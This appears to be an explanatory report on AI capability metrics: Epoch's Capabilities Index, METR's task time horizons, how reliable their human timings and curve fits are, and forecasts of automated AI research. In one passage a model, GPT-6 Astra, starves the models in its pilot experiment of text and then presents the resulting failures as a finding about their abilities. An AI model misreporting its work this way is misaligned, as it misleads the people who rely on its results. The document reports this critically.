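The ECI has no official list of weights. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

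| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better but saturates sooner.

Overlapping benchmarks allow the method to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test, and a new model scored 75% on a hard one. A third model took both, scoring 90% on the easy test and 25% on the hard one. If the slopes are equal, the steps in the log-odds table are enough to place all three models on one scale. The third model is two steps above the easy test's difficulty and one step below the hard test's, so the hard test is three steps harder. The old model is level with the easy test's difficulty and the new model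 is one step above the hard test's, so the new model is four steps ahead of the old one. The new model would score about 99% on the easy test, which could no longer distinguish it from an even better model.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable. A one-point gain does have a meaning on each benchmark, though. On ARC-AGI, for example, it raises the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 23%.

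The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the steady rise in leading models' capability scores is a finding about the data, unlike the smooth path of Kott and colleagues' figure of merit for small arms. The scores still depend on judgement about which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions.

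Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a hold-out test, Ho and colleagues extended the trend from data up to September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They had deliberately chosen a difficult starting point, just as reasoning models arrived, so the small error supports the method.

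It is harder to say whether progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues' automated search for a bend in the trend placed one in April 2024, with capability growing 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure found a bend 38% of the time on average. The answer also depends on the unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure, including the ECI, has units that always represent the same amount of capability. If points at the top of the scale represent smaller improvements than points at the bottom, a bend in the chart could come from the scale. This objection matters less for forecasting test results, because the equation converts any ECI value back into expected scores.

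Estimates at the top of the scale are also the least certain. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores provide little evidence of how hard it is. In 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still far beyond the best models, but suspected that the method overstated their difficulty. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Scores for individual models can also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points below its October figure.

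### What one number hides

Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on an index made only from software engineering benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics, at 170. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the same software advantage in most generations of Anthropic's Claude models. A company that used the general index to choose a model for programming would pick the wrong one.

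A single scale fits humans even less well than it fits models. Most humans do almost perfectly on tests of abstract reasoning such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the reverse. No single ranking can put humans above those models on one test and below them on the other, so *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability number with four.

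Some qualities are missing from the benchmarks altogether. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work and graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a grading list, which is still a failing score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.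 The resulting models, like the F-5E, can be weak in a characteristic that the measure left out.

The earlier round had only eleven work tasks, all from one research organisation, and people had to grade the results. Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. An average that drops tasks as models master them will understate progress, so this series, too, needs a fixed set of tasks before anyone extrapolates it.

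An index is still a better guide to the general pace of AI progress than most single benchmarks. It covers more kinds of task, remains useful after individual tests saturate, and is less affected by a faulty test. Ho and colleagues checked how well their capability scores predicted task time horizons, the length of task a model can complete. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the scores explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath did better than the index, at 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average.

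## The length of task an AI system can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the task time horizon in March 2025. It expresses an AI system's ability in human working time, a unit employers already use. An employer can't work out from an ECI score of 160 whether a system could take over a day's programming. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The system itself usually works several times faster, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the system can run unattended.

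### From human timings to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

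The AI system then attempts each task six times. Scoring is automatic, but reviewers look at runs in which the system may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but its difficulty term, log₂t, comes from timing humans.

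Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

To find the 80% horizon, the forecaster sets p to 0.8, which makes the log-odds ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times to halve the 60 minutes. The answer is about 12 minutes. (METR (2026) writes the curve with natural logarithms, which would make β about 0.87 in this example.)

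The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and a system may do much better on some than on others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires each task to be a single piece of work. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand humans could share them out.

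### METR's measurements

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They compared models going back to 2019 on 170 tasks, combining two existing sets, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new, shorter tasks. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real software work, within five years AI systems would automate many tasks that take humans a month.

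METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and retested 14 of its 33 models. The table gives some of the horizons in minutes, with error ranges in brackets. (METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026 that affected its measurements, so its later figures differ somewhat.)

| Model | First suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
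| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new tasks changed the trend as well as the individual horizons. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The choice of tasks therefore affects the slope of the trend, much as the choice of weights does in a scoring model.

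Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and she put only a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The error range was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks.

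In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer tasks in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and that the doubling time on METR's earlier chart was four months.

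The horizon has several strengths as a figure of merit. Unlike a benchmark score, it has no fixed ceiling, although METR has to keep finding longer tasks to measure it. It places GPT-4, at a few minutes, on the same scale as models that can do a day's work. It is also closer to a functional parameter than training compute is, because it describes work that someone might want done.

### Rough timings for long tasks

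The human timings are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. METR's enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Barry, commenting on a reanalysis of METR's data, recalled hearing that for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

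*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these problems matter. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many humans give up. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two humans would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

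ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, long tasks would seem shorter than they are. This would understate recent horizons more than early ones, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from AI models' results, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks that humans have completed. This is cheaper than timing people on every task and could supply many missing timings, but it makes the horizon less independent of model scores. For example, a task that takes humans a week but is easy for AI would get too short an estimate.

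Another problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that the steps are equal. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

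This doesn't explain the recent acceleration. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, doubling about every six months. Most of that rise was in the easy range. Over the following year, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours, doubling roughly every three months in the harder range. Even the bottom of the error range for Claude Opus 4.6 would imply a doubling time of just under five months.

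### Why 50%?

A company that can't easily check an AI system's work will care more about an 80% or 99% horizon than a 50% one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR says the two have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

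The choice of curve also matters more at high success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a curve on which a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If the 50% horizon is one hour on both this curve and METR's, the 80% horizon is 19 minutes on this curve and 12 minutes on METR's. The 99% horizon is 52 seconds on this curve, nearly three times the 18 seconds on METR's.

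An 80% success rate can mean more than one thing. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length from the average success rate over all tasks of that length. The second is lower when success is likely, because very hard tasks lower the average more than very easy ones raise it. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, the analysis gave 80% horizons of about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The two definitions agree at 50%, which is a good reason to use 50% for the trend, even if a buyer needs a different success rate.

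*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to measuring time horizons at any fixed success rate, because humans also fail more often as tasks get longer. It instead compares AI success rates with human ones and finds that AI could reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. METR has given the human success rates little weight because it says its contractors had poor incentives to finish long tasks. If METR is right about the incentives, the comparison sets the human standard too low.

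### Tasks with a clear right answer

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and knowledge built up over years. METR accepts this limitation and compares a two-hour task in its suite to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. It has also found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole.

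METR also found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the horizons themselves differed greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Someone forecasting AI performance on legal work might cautiously use the doubling time from software, but not the horizon in hours.

The November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs, none of which they considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up since reasoning models appeared may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Developers can train a model on thousands of programming problems because a computer can mark each attempt, but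 they have no equivalent way to mark a model's choice of research question.

### When would the horizon reach a month?

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks requires log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings. The time this takes depends on the fitted rate.

| Doubling time | Time from one hour to one month |
|---|---|
| 7 months (Kwa and colleagues, since 2019) | 52 months |
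| 165 days (first suite, since 2023) | 40 months |
| 131 days (enlarged suite, since 2023) | 32 months |
| 4 months | 30 months |
| 89 days (enlarged suite, since 2024) | 21 months |

Forecasts extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour task length in February 2025 range from November 2026 to June 2029. Most of the difference comes from how far back the fit starts. Changing the task suite while keeping the 2023 start moves the date by eight months.

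Errors in the horizon matter less than errors in the growth rate. If all the horizons are wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the starting point is off by 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into estimating the growth rate than the latest model's exact horizon.

The growth rate may also change. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons were growing tenfold a year by early 2026, doubling every three and a half months. It attributes this pace to developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of spending on compute, so developers could multiply it quickly, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up a large part. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under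 Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the horizon's growth rate as proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

METR defends its exponential curve by pointing out that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so the upper limit can't be estimated from the data. Porter and co-authors described the same problem for the Pearl curve. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that several growth curves fit about equally well, so we can't choose which curve to extend based on past fit alone.

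### From horizons to automated research

Some forecasters use the horizon to predict when AI will automate AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, as calling the horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". These forecasts require assumptions about how long a horizon an automated researcher needs and whether successive doublings get easier. In the group's January 2026 model, changing only the assumption about doublings could move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

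METR has also looked for direct evidence that AI is speeding up research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates, without relying on time horizons, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

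With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

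The index is rising twice as fast, but that would halve the doubling time of the horizon only if each extra point on the index multiplied the horizon by the same amount at every level.

Tom Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which produces better models. He argues that a doubling of speed without a matching increase in compute rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck, though compute could still become one later. METR (2026) was more cautious about Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested in September. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

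Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) rejects using benchmark horizons to infer how long a task AI can complete in real work. It compares 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies about 12 minutes.

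Naam discusses the objection that real work includes impossible tasks, which could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length, the system in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of one hour, has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls from 12 minutes to about two and a half. If 19% are impossible, it falls to 23 seconds. The 50% horizon stays above half an hour in both cases. A large gap at 80% is therefore weak evidence about ability without knowing how many of the tasks a human could have done.

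Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Impossible tasks can't easily explain this, because they divide every horizon by the same constant, and so don't change the growth rate, as long as their share and the slope of the curve stay the same. The slow growth is therefore better evidence for his view than the size of the gap, although the data cover only four months at one company.
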